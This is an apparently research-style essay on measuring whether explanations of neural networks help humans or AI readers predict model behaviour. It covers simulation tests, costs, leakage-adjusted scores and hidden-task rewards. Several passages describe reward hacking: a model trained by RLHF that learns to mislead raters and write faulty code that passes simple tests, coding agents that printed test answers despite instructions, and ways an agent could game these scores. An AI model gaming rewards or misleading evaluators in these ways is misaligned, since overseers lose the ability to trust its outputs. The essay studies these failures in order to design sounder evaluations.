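*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input, and a prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to produce a different output.

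Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the second version easier to score by supplying the edit and asking people to predict its effect. Suppose the model *M* gives the answer *y* to the input *x*, and *e* is an explanation of that answer. A person *h* predicts the model's answer to an edited input *x′*, and the gain from the explanation is

$$\Delta = P\big(h(x,y,e,x') = M(x')\big) - P\big(h(x,y,x') = M(x')\big).$$

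One of their models classified film reviews, and it rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". One explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that counted most towards a positive rating. Both words are still in the edited version, so a reader can work out that the rating should stay positive. Among people who saw this explanation or one other kind, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

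Forward simulation tests whether people have learned a general rule, while asking them to predict the output for an edited input tests whether they know the reason for one particular answer. The two tests can favour different explanations. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), explanations that stayed stable across similar inputs worked best for edited inputs. For new inputs, faithful explanations and sparse ones (those that mention few features) did equally well without time pressure, but sparse ones did better with it. An agent rewarded on a test with time pressure would therefore learn to leave features out of its explanations.

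### How many people does a test need?

Suppose people predict 62% of a model's answers correctly without an explanation and 68% with one, and each person answers 32 questions. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 8 points. People also differ in ability. If that adds a standard deviation of 10 points, the total, *σ*, is about 13. To detect a difference of *d* = 6 points, each group needs

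$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 75$$

people, or 150 in all. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With only 30 people per group, it would miss the difference more than half the time.

Even with unlimited questions, each group would need 44 people because people differ in ability. Those differences may be larger than assumed here. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a set of studies of image classifiers, participants' scores had standard deviations of about 15 to 36 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, each group would need 175 people.

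Testing the same people before and after they read the explanation prevents differences in ability between people from affecting the comparison. About 31 people would then be enough if everyone improved by the same amount. However, they may improve simply through practice.

An agent that refines its explanations in small steps needs much more precise measurements. The first design would need about 670 people per group to tell apart two explanations whose gains differ by 2 points.

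### Small and uneven gains

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students, who gave 2,166 answers about two small classifiers, one for film reviews and one that predicted income from census data. In the forward test, students first studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output on new ones. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The model was wrong on half the test items, so a student who always gave the true answer would score 50%.

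Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons were clearly positive. LIME, which lists the features that pushed a prediction one way or the other, raised people's accuracy on the census data by 11 points (± 9). Explanations that showed a similar training example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points (± 8.6). With 20 comparisons, about one "significant" result could be expected by chance even if no explanation helped.

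A much larger experiment suggests that the benefit depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of heatmap, which mark the parts of an image that mattered for a classifier's output, on 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant saw one kind of heatmap or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without heatmaps.

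One classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last round of training, people who had seen the best heatmaps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. For a leaf classifier, the best methods raised people's average accuracy from about 75% to 85%. No heatmap helped on a third task, which used two species of fox that the classifier often confused.

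The researchers' explanation is that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which property of that part. The location is enough if the classifier relied on the snow, but a bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show which property of the ear mattered. This explanation fits their data, since heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike.

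More recent work studies explanations that language models write about their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, such as one about a sports car instead of a car. Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question, then read its explanation of the first answer and predicted again. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. If all 700 answers in each round were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so the study is too small to establish an overall gain.

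The participants' notes show when explanations helped. GPT-4 explained one answer by mentioning a programme that provides free school lunches, and a participant could apply this fact directly to the altered question. On another question, the explanation covered only the case in which "all conditions align". The altered question changed one of the conditions, so the participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would change its answer.

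None of these studies gave people descriptions of SAE latents or text from a natural-language autoencoder. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested such tools in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, but with an AI model making the predictions, and found no improvement.

### Feeling that one understands

Hong and Roth's participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After they read the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose by only 2 points. One participant predicted correctly at first, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and switched to the wrong answer.

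*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) found an even sharper mismatch. Its 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, predicted whether a detector would label a text as human-written or machine-written. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP (which also gives each word a weight) or Anchor (which gives if-then rules).

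| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rated helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.51 |

People rated LIME's explanations the most helpful, but those were the only ones that made their predictions worse. The two small gains could easily be chance, but the drop probably wasn't (p = 0.006). LIME showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP scored every word, and the researchers suspect that this difference in length explains part of the result.

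In the other studies, ratings were a poor guide to how much explanations helped people, though higher ratings did not go with worse performance. Hase and Bansal found no sign that students who rated an explanation higher predicted better afterwards, although their data could not rule out a modest link. Kim and colleagues showed people a bird classifier's predictions with heatmaps. Participants judged 72% of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67% of the wrong ones. Across Kim and colleagues' studies, participants rated their understanding of the method lower after seeing their own scores.

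People are sometimes more confident when their predictions are right. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people who predicted an image classifier's output reported an average confidence of 2.95 on a four-point scale when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong. All of them had explanations, so the comparison doesn't show whether reading one raised their confidence by the right amount. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats a positive correlation between simulation scores and people's judgements of usefulness as established. The experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Schoenegger and colleagues give good reason to doubt that this correlation holds in general.

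Researchers still collect such ratings because they are easy to get. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measures perceived understanding and trust for explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What happens when approval is the reward

An agent rewarded for high helpfulness ratings would choose LIME from the three methods in the table. With training, it could also learn to write in whatever style makes people feel that they understand.

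In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a related setting. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human judgements. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. With a reward model built from ordinary chat preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

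The trained model had learned to choose evidence selectively, invent evidence, and build consistent arguments for false conclusions. In a parallel experiment on programming, it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run. Nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried the type of probe that had worked well on the model with the 2024 trigger, but it detected the misleading answers no better than chance.

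Explanations of neural networks are probably at least as vulnerable, because few readers can check a claim about an attention head without running an experiment, whereas a reader with more time could check an answer against the passage. The simulation test removes the most direct incentive to persuade, because a convincing explanation that leads people to wrong predictions lowers the score.

### Cost and delay

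Studies with online participants can cost little. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 for a session with 21 predictions, or about 7 cents each, and Kim and colleagues spent $70 on a study with 50 people. Wen and colleagues paid more for careful judgements, at $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute decision about a passage and up to $9 for one about a program.

A training run doesn't need a precise score for each explanation, because random errors partly cancel out over many explanations. Collecting five predictions for each of 50,000 explanations would cost $17,500 at 7 cents per prediction, or $500,000 at $2. A large AI company could afford either, although predictions would cost far more if only specialists could follow the explanations.

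Delay may be the bigger obstacle. Schoenegger and colleagues took about three weeks to recruit 36 people. Even if a standing pool of participants could return scores within a day, waiting for them at every step of a 500-step training run would take more than 16 months. The automated search in *Pando* took about a day. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also describes human studies as hard to scale, and many researchers now use language models instead of human participants.

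### How an agent could raise the score

Using a pool of regular participants creates another problem, because they improve with practice. Colin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for always testing the same people first without explanations and then with them, since some of the improvement may come from practice. Schoenegger and colleagues, who used this order, acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of practice from that of the explanations. Participants who return week after week will also get to know the target model. Their accuracy without explanations will rise, so an equally good explanation will receive a smaller reward.

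Assigning new participants at random to read an explanation or not avoids this problem but requires the larger samples calculated above. The comparison group should also get something to read. Colin and colleagues gave one group heatmaps that had nothing to do with the classifier, to check whether extra material of any kind makes people pay more attention. On the husky task, these people did slightly worse than those with no heatmap.

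The easiest way for an agent to cheat is to put the answer in the explanation. If participants can read "the model will answer yes" while they predict, they will be right without learning anything about the model. Less obvious versions of this occur in real studies. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment in which people predicted a model's output from the explanation alone. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants saw how much each concept contributed to the classification of the text they were judging. The classifiers were also right on 80–90% of those texts, so a participant could score 80–90% by ignoring the explanation and classifying the texts correctly.

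A grader can prevent most of this by choosing the test questions only after the agent has submitted its explanation, and by including as many wrong outputs as right ones. Edits to inputs should also be balanced. Hase and Bansal chose edits that changed the output half the time, because otherwise people could do well by always predicting no change. Hiding the explanation during the test also helps, but it makes the task partly a memory test, as some of their students complained. Later researchers have instead tried to measure how much an explanation reveals the answer and adjust the score for it.

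An agent could also score well by giving explanations that commit it to very little. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) considers only the edited inputs for which an explanation implies an answer, and measures how often that answer is right. An explanation that covers one trivial case could score 100%, so the paper also measures how widely each explanation applies. Hase and Bansal avoid the problem by having people predict the model's output for every item.

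An agent can still benefit in small ways from persuading participants. If they answer only yes or no, the agent loses no reward when its explanation turns their hesitation into false certainty. It could lose reward if participants gave probabilities instead and were scored on their average squared error, known as the Brier score. Suppose participants are 70% sure of every answer before reading the explanation and right 61% of the time, and afterwards are 90% sure and right 63% of the time. Their accuracy improves, but their Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.31, so an agent rewarded on that score would lose reward.

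The test also depends on well-chosen inputs, as every predictive score does. If every husky in the test photographs stands on snow and no wolf does, the explanations "the model recognises the dog's face" and "the model recognises snow" predict the model's answers equally well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) warns that a wrong explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature.

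### What only a human reader can show

Automatic scores compare an explanation with the model, whereas the simulation test also depends on what a person can absorb, remember and apply. Their results can differ widely. Colin and colleagues measured each heatmap method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it marked as important and recording how far the classifier's confidence fell. Some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and three automatic scores for how well heatmaps located the object.

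The test also subtracts what people could have worked out for themselves, so a true but obvious explanation gets no credit. The result therefore depends on who reads the explanation. An engineer may already know what an online volunteer would learn from it, or may benefit from an explanation the volunteer can't follow. If the purpose is to help safety auditors, the participants should be auditors, who are scarce and expensive.

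Developers are therefore more likely to afford the test as an occasional check than as the reward at every step. They could train an agent on a cheaper score, then periodically give a sample of its explanations to new readers. If the cheaper score keeps rising while people's predictions stop improving, the agent has probably begun to exploit the score. With the figures from the worked example, a check that can detect a 6-point gain needs 150 people, which costs about $210 at the $1.40 per person that Colin and colleagues paid.

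## Can an AI predictor take the place of the human reader?

Recruiting human readers can take weeks, but a language model can read an explanation and predict the target model's answer in seconds. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) used an AI reader's predictions as a training signal. A small version of the experiment, including training, takes about 2.5 hours and costs $6.25 in fees. At that price, developers could score an agent's explanations at every training step. However, an explanation that helps an AI reader may not help a person.

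### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced this kind of test for free-text explanations and called it counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 was asked if it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said no. Its explanation was factually sound but misled the reader about how it would answer.

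Let *C* be the set of new questions for which an explanation implies an answer, *h*(*x′*) the implied answer and *M*(*x′*) the model's real one. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = M(x')], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity of pairs in } C.$$

On yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, the precision of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

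The researchers then tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human readers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, people agreed with one another at 0.50 and with GPT-4 at 0.49. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-4 was about as good a substitute as another person, but this is a low standard on the second task, where people agreed little with one another. The researchers suggested using the AI reader's score as a reward for reinforcement learning.

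### Explanations that give the answer away

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for explanations that simply state the answer the reader has to predict. Their reader, a small language model, predicts the target's output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it "leaks" the output. For each example, the gain is 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then give the two averages equal weight:

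$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\overline{\text{gain}}_{\text{leaking}} + \overline{\text{gain}}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

For example, suppose 90 leaking explanations raise accuracy by 20 points and 10 non-leaking ones lower it by 10. The plain average is a gain of 17 points, but the adjusted score is only 5.

Adjusting for leaking can reverse a ranking. On a set of common-sense questions, one system's explanations let the reader predict 92.3% of outputs, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. After the adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones 14.7. Leaking is not a fault in itself, since about 85% of the human explanations on this dataset leaked too.

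Three of the researchers also did the AI reader's prediction task on 600 examples. Of the 159 explanations that corrected the AI reader's prediction, only 50 corrected the human's. Another 104 made no difference to the human, often because the human could already predict the output from the input. The rank correlation between the AI reader's gains from the explanations and the human's was 0.29. Today's language models are far more capable than that 2020 reader, but their greater knowledge creates another problem.

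### A reader that already knows the answer

Like the human participants mentioned earlier, an AI reader can predict most of a good classifier's outputs by doing the classification task and ignoring the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports high agreement between the reader's predictions and the classifier's outputs even when the reader received only a task description and the class names, with no explanation or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Telling the reader to simulate the classifier didn't improve agreement.

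Subtracting the reader's accuracy without the explanation removes credit for answers the reader could already predict, but if that accuracy is 95%, even a perfect explanation can add only 5 points. Hase and Potts therefore wrote varied edits to each question and kept those on which the target and the reader disagreed about the correct answer, so the reader has to learn something about the target to predict it. The choice of reader then also determines the test questions, so an agent will get the most reward by explaining behavior that this particular reader would not have predicted.

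### Training against an AI reader

Hase and Potts rewarded a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its other answers. In the simpler experiment, they added a cue to each question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The reader saw the model's reasoning and had to predict what the model would answer without the cue. Good reasoning therefore had to show correctly whether the cue had changed the answer.

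On one set of logic questions, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the reader caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to cues that the model had not seen in training. Training helped much less with dissuading cues, which argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. On a combined measure of catches and false alarms, the score rose from 34% to 72% for persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones, even when the researchers trained on dissuading cues directly.

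With the more varied edits, the gain was about 2 points. On two of four datasets, a reader who never saw the reasoning improved as well, so the gain there came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better explanations. A model that explains itself can earn reward this way, unlike an interpretability agent that explains a fixed target.

The researchers also gave extra weight to reasoning that corrected the reader's prediction. Reasoning can do this only when the reader would otherwise be wrong, which mostly happens when the cue has swayed the model. Too much weight could therefore teach the model to follow cues more often.

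### Claims from real conversations

Planted cues are a narrow test because the experimenter knows the likely cause in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that looks for causes nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with a chatbot.
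2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers after each edit, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, but still in about 57% of answers with the names "upper" and "lower". The agent concluded that names suggesting a range caused the mistake, even when Gemma traced the arithmetic correctly.

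The researchers turn each edit into a claim that the edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discard claims in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true. With 30 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates can have a standard error of up to 13 points, so discarding the middle range removes many doubtful cases. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that the agent considered worth testing.

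The labels don't depend on the agent's written explanation, so a mistaken explanation can't make them wrong, but the agent does choose which edits the test contains. Language-model filters removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't reproduce, leaving 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma. An investigation for the evaluation set cost about $1.90 in fees.

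### Do interpretability tools help the predictor?

Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call one interpretability tool up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). These are the AUROC scores for Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
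|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse at predicting. The researchers also found no uplift on a second target model, on the unfiltered claims, or on a model that reasons before answering. They had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on each tool's prompts and settings, but that gave no uplift either.

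The predictors used what the tools gave them. NLA descriptions made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. In one case, a user asked what goals were set by streamers on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor decided that Gemma had chosen xqc because it was famous, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

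A language-model judge then searched the NLA descriptions for any explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found one for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001. This helps explain why the same tools did better in some auditing games. In those games, a planted behaviour can leave its topic in the activations even if the prompt doesn't mention it, whereas in a CHIVE claim the suspected cause is already visible in the prompt and the task is to predict whether it affects the behaviour.

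One defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had done this. They described the behaviour in each case to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause, and both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result still weakens the claim that the NLA was needed.

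The researchers acknowledge limits to the negative result. The predictors could read activations but not change them. Editing the prompt would run the experiment that defines the answer, and steering or patching would come close to doing so. This restriction rules out the interventions that provide much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability. Nobody knows the highest score that reading activations alone could achieve. The activations may lack the relevant causal information, or they may contain it in a form that current tools don't extract.

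The explanations also describe only behaviour. An explanation such as "The parameter names mislead Gemma" doesn't identify the parts of the network that produce the error. Anyone with access to the target could run the edit, so the test is a proxy for harder questions where no clean edit exists, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced an answer.

### Training a model to predict itself

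Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the measured answer. They did this with two models. Claude Opus ran the investigations for Qwen3-8B, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement can't have come from a stronger investigator.

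Both models improved on new conversations, on transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool and on questions with planted hints, although their training had not targeted hints. On the new conversations and red-teaming transcripts, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 given the same material. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in every case that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer would change and 9% of those where it wouldn't. On that test, the larger model ranked cases better than before but still identified only 11% of those where the answer would change.

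The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. Another group found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but on the narrower task of judging planted hints.

After training to write full explanations, the larger model got better at recognising when a planted hint had influenced it, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one didn't improve. The researchers then gave explanations of new conversations to five AI readers of different strengths. The trained models confidently named specific edits that were often wrong, so their explanations misled the strong readers, which would have predicted better from the transcript alone. The weak readers still benefited. The same explanation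 could therefore earn a positive reward from a weak reader and a negative one from a strong reader.

### Writing for an AI reader

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh and colleagues had coding agents design regression models for an AI reader to interpret. GPT-4o used each model's printed description to answer questions, such as what the model predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given output. The agents could see 43 of these tests while they worked, and the researchers held back another 157 for later.

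One of the best results, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the new tests. It predicted almost as well as TabPFN, a strong black-box model that passed only 17%. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much less accurately. The researchers tested the models from one run on 16 new datasets, and the agents' designs still offered the best combinations of accuracy and readability. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85, respectively.

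Some designs did far worse on the new tests than on the original 43. The researchers inspected these designs and found that many printed the answers to the tests, although the agents had been instructed not to do this. Among the remaining designs, scores on the two sets of tests correlated at 0.65.

New questions exposed this cheating, but they may not expose a description that leaves out part of the model. HingeEBM prints a simple equation but also uses a hidden second predictor to correct the equation's errors. Singh and colleagues fitted it to data in which the output rises by 1.5 for each unit of *x₂* above zero and by 0.3 below zero. The printed equation gave a slope of 1.54 everywhere. At *x₂* = −1, with the other inputs at zero, it implies an output of about −1.65, while the function behind the data gives −0.3. The hidden predictor accounts for the change in slope, but a reader can't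 see that from the equation. The printout also wrongly calls the model a ridge regression.

At least four of the ten designs that the researchers highlight separate the displayed equation from the full predictor in some way. One of these scores 80% on the new tests, the highest of the ten. A grader could check for this separation by comparing the displayed equation's results with the full predictor's on many inputs, especially unusual ones.

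The designs were still useful to other agents. GPT-4o, again the judge, rated four agents on 13 data-analysis problems. Giving them the new library raised their average ratings by between 8% and 73%, while pointing them to existing interpretable-model libraries had little effect.

### When AI and human readers disagree

Differences in knowledge can make an AI reader too strict or too lenient. If it already knows what an explanation teaches, the score may understate how much a person would learn. If it shares a false belief with the target, it may give credit for something the explanation leaves out. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" would lead most people to expect the target to say that pigs can use them. If the target wrongly believes that pigs aren't omnivores, it will say they can't. An AI reader with the same belief would predict this answer correctly, while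 most people would get it wrong. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* therefore asks readers to fill gaps with human knowledge, but this instruction may not stop an AI reader from using its own knowledge.

An explanation that an AI reader can use may still be unreadable to a person. A person may give up on a table of thirty thresholds that a language model can follow, and a reader trained together with the explaining agent could learn a private code, as an NLA's reconstructor might. But complexity can also lower an AI reader's score. Singh and colleagues' agents kept their printouts short so that GPT-4o could work through them, and GPT-5.4 gave lower scores to several complicated printouts. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an AI reader gained more from a plain template quoting the most influential sentence than from a fluent rewrite. People often favour fluent text, so human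 approval and an AI reader's score could push an agent towards different styles.

The agent and the reader may also miss the same things, especially if they are versions of the same model. The agent could omit a step that both assume, and the reader would fill it in without detecting the gap. Karvonen and colleagues used models from several companies as readers to check that their result didn't depend on Claude. This helps, but models trained on similar text may still make the same assumptions.

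How much these differences matter depends on who will use the explanations. If an AI auditor will use them, that auditor is the right reader for the test, and it matters less whether people find the text difficult. If people will use them, the AI reader's score still needs the periodic checks with human readers described earlier.

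## Can a reward be designed that only understanding earns?

An agent can earn every reward discussed so far without understanding the target model, often because it can guess what the grader will test. One proposal is to hide the tests, so the agent has to produce something useful for questions it has never seen. Other proposals penalize explanations for their length or check the research behind them.

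### Tasks the researcher never sees

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) divides interpretability research between two agents, one that develops methods and one that applies them. The reward comes from five steps:

1. The first agent writes an interpretability method, which is a piece of code.
2. The method runs on the target model and stores an interpretation of it, such as a set of SAE weights or circuits. It does this without knowing the tasks.
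3. The second agent attempts each hidden task without the method, and the grader records its performance *P* and the computation *C* it used.
4. The second agent attempts the same task with the method and the stored interpretation.
5. The first agent's reward is the improvement, averaged over *n* tasks:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t\big(P_t^{\text{with}} - P_t^{\text{without}},\;\; C_t^{\text{without}} - C_t^{\text{with}}\big).$$

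The computation in step 2 doesn't count, because one interpretation is meant to serve many tasks.

All the tasks concern the target's behaviour. The second agent might have to estimate how well the target would do with the best possible prompt, or predict which new training example would improve it most. In a good task, the answer takes a lot of work to predict from behaviour alone, a program can check it with little computation, and interpretability could in principle make it easier to find. Finding the answer may take a large brute-force search, but the grader needs to do this only once per task. The author rules out AI judges because the first agent could learn their biases, and expects about 25 tasks to be enough for training, validation and testing.

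This design removes one easy source of reward. A probe trained for a single task earns little, because the first agent has to finish its method before the tasks appear.

Suppose the reward equals the gain in accuracy plus 0.1 times the share of computation saved. The second agent scores 0.60 alone and 0.70 with the method, using 60% less computation, so the reward is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. But suppose a better prompt would have raised the unaided agent's score to 0.72 without using more computation. Against that baseline, the same method earns −0.02 + 0.06 = 0.04. The reward is still positive because the method saves computation, even though its answers are less accurate than those of the better-prompted agent. With a weight of 0.03 on computation, the reward would be slightly negative. The author concedes that the computation term may need precise tuning, which could be too expensive to do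 by experiment.

### Stored answers and small copies

The easiest way to earn this reward is to exploit the uncounted computation in step 2. The first agent could run the target on a million varied prompts and store the answers, or train a small network to imitate it. The second agent could then use the stored answers or the small network instead of running the target, which would save a lot of computation without explaining how the target works.

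A theorem in *Pando* helps explain why this loophole is hard to close. Under the theorem, a tool can't raise the best achievable accuracy unless its output contains information about the target's answers beyond what the evaluator already has. An evaluator who can run the target without limit already has access to every answer, so a white-box method can help only by reducing the work needed to get them. A small copy of the target does that too. In the discussion of *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, the author agreed that the second agent should have only limited access to the target. The grader could also give the unaided agent the same free preparation time, but with black-box access only. Both sides could then use stored answers and copies, so the advantage from these would largely cancel out.

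*Pando* also tested part of the design. Its second agent is a fixed pair of language models. One infers the target's hidden rule from ten decisions and the output of one tool, and the other applies that rule to 90 new cases. When the target gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each input detail affected the decision, raised accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. When the target had learned to explain its rule honestly, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. The task was always to predict decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a method would help with new kinds of task.

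Hiding the tasks may not keep them secret either. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) studies agents that prepare materials for unknown future tasks in fields other than interpretability. The agents anticipated the tests mainly in the two settings where past records and examples gave clues about them. A set of 25 tasks about prompts and training examples could be just as predictable. The proposed algorithm also updates the first agent using its reward on the hidden tasks. After enough rounds, the agent will have adapted to those tasks without reading them, so a fair final test needs tasks that have never contributed to the reward.

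The author doesn't expect success on this reward to guarantee insight. Assuming that the optimisation works, *Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives these probabilities for where progress will first level off:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Full translation of the network into understandable concepts | 5% |
| General structures, such as circuits, that account for much of its performance | 35% |
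| A collection of task-specific networks with no systematic insight | 25% |
| Methods using only inputs and outputs beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

The third and fourth outcomes add up to 40%. In both, the reward would rise while people learned little about the network. One reader objected that the stored interpretation doesn't have to be interpretable, and the author agreed. The author thinks penalizing length might prevent both outcomes.

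### Explanations that pay for their own length

The minimum description length principle scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to write it down to the bits needed to write down the data once the explanation is known. The best explanation has the lowest total. An explanation that just stores a million answers takes as many bits to write down as the answers themselves, so it saves nothing.

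*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the principle to SAEs and discusses several cases in which the shortest description has more intuitive features. The earlier example of coloured shapes shows how this can happen. A dictionary of a hundred pairs, such as "red triangle", scored better on L0 than one with ten colours and ten shapes. But both dictionaries need the same number of bits to identify a coloured shape, since log₂ 100 = 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6. The dictionary with separate colours and shapes has 80 fewer directions to write down, so its total description is shorter.

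A small copy of a network that gives the same answers is a short description of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't explain the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, tries to avoid this problem with a method it calls surprise accounting. The total surprise is the surprise in the explanation, meaning how many things in it "just worked out" for no stated reason, plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

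ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* analyzes a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each result could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so each result then has only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise.

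| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
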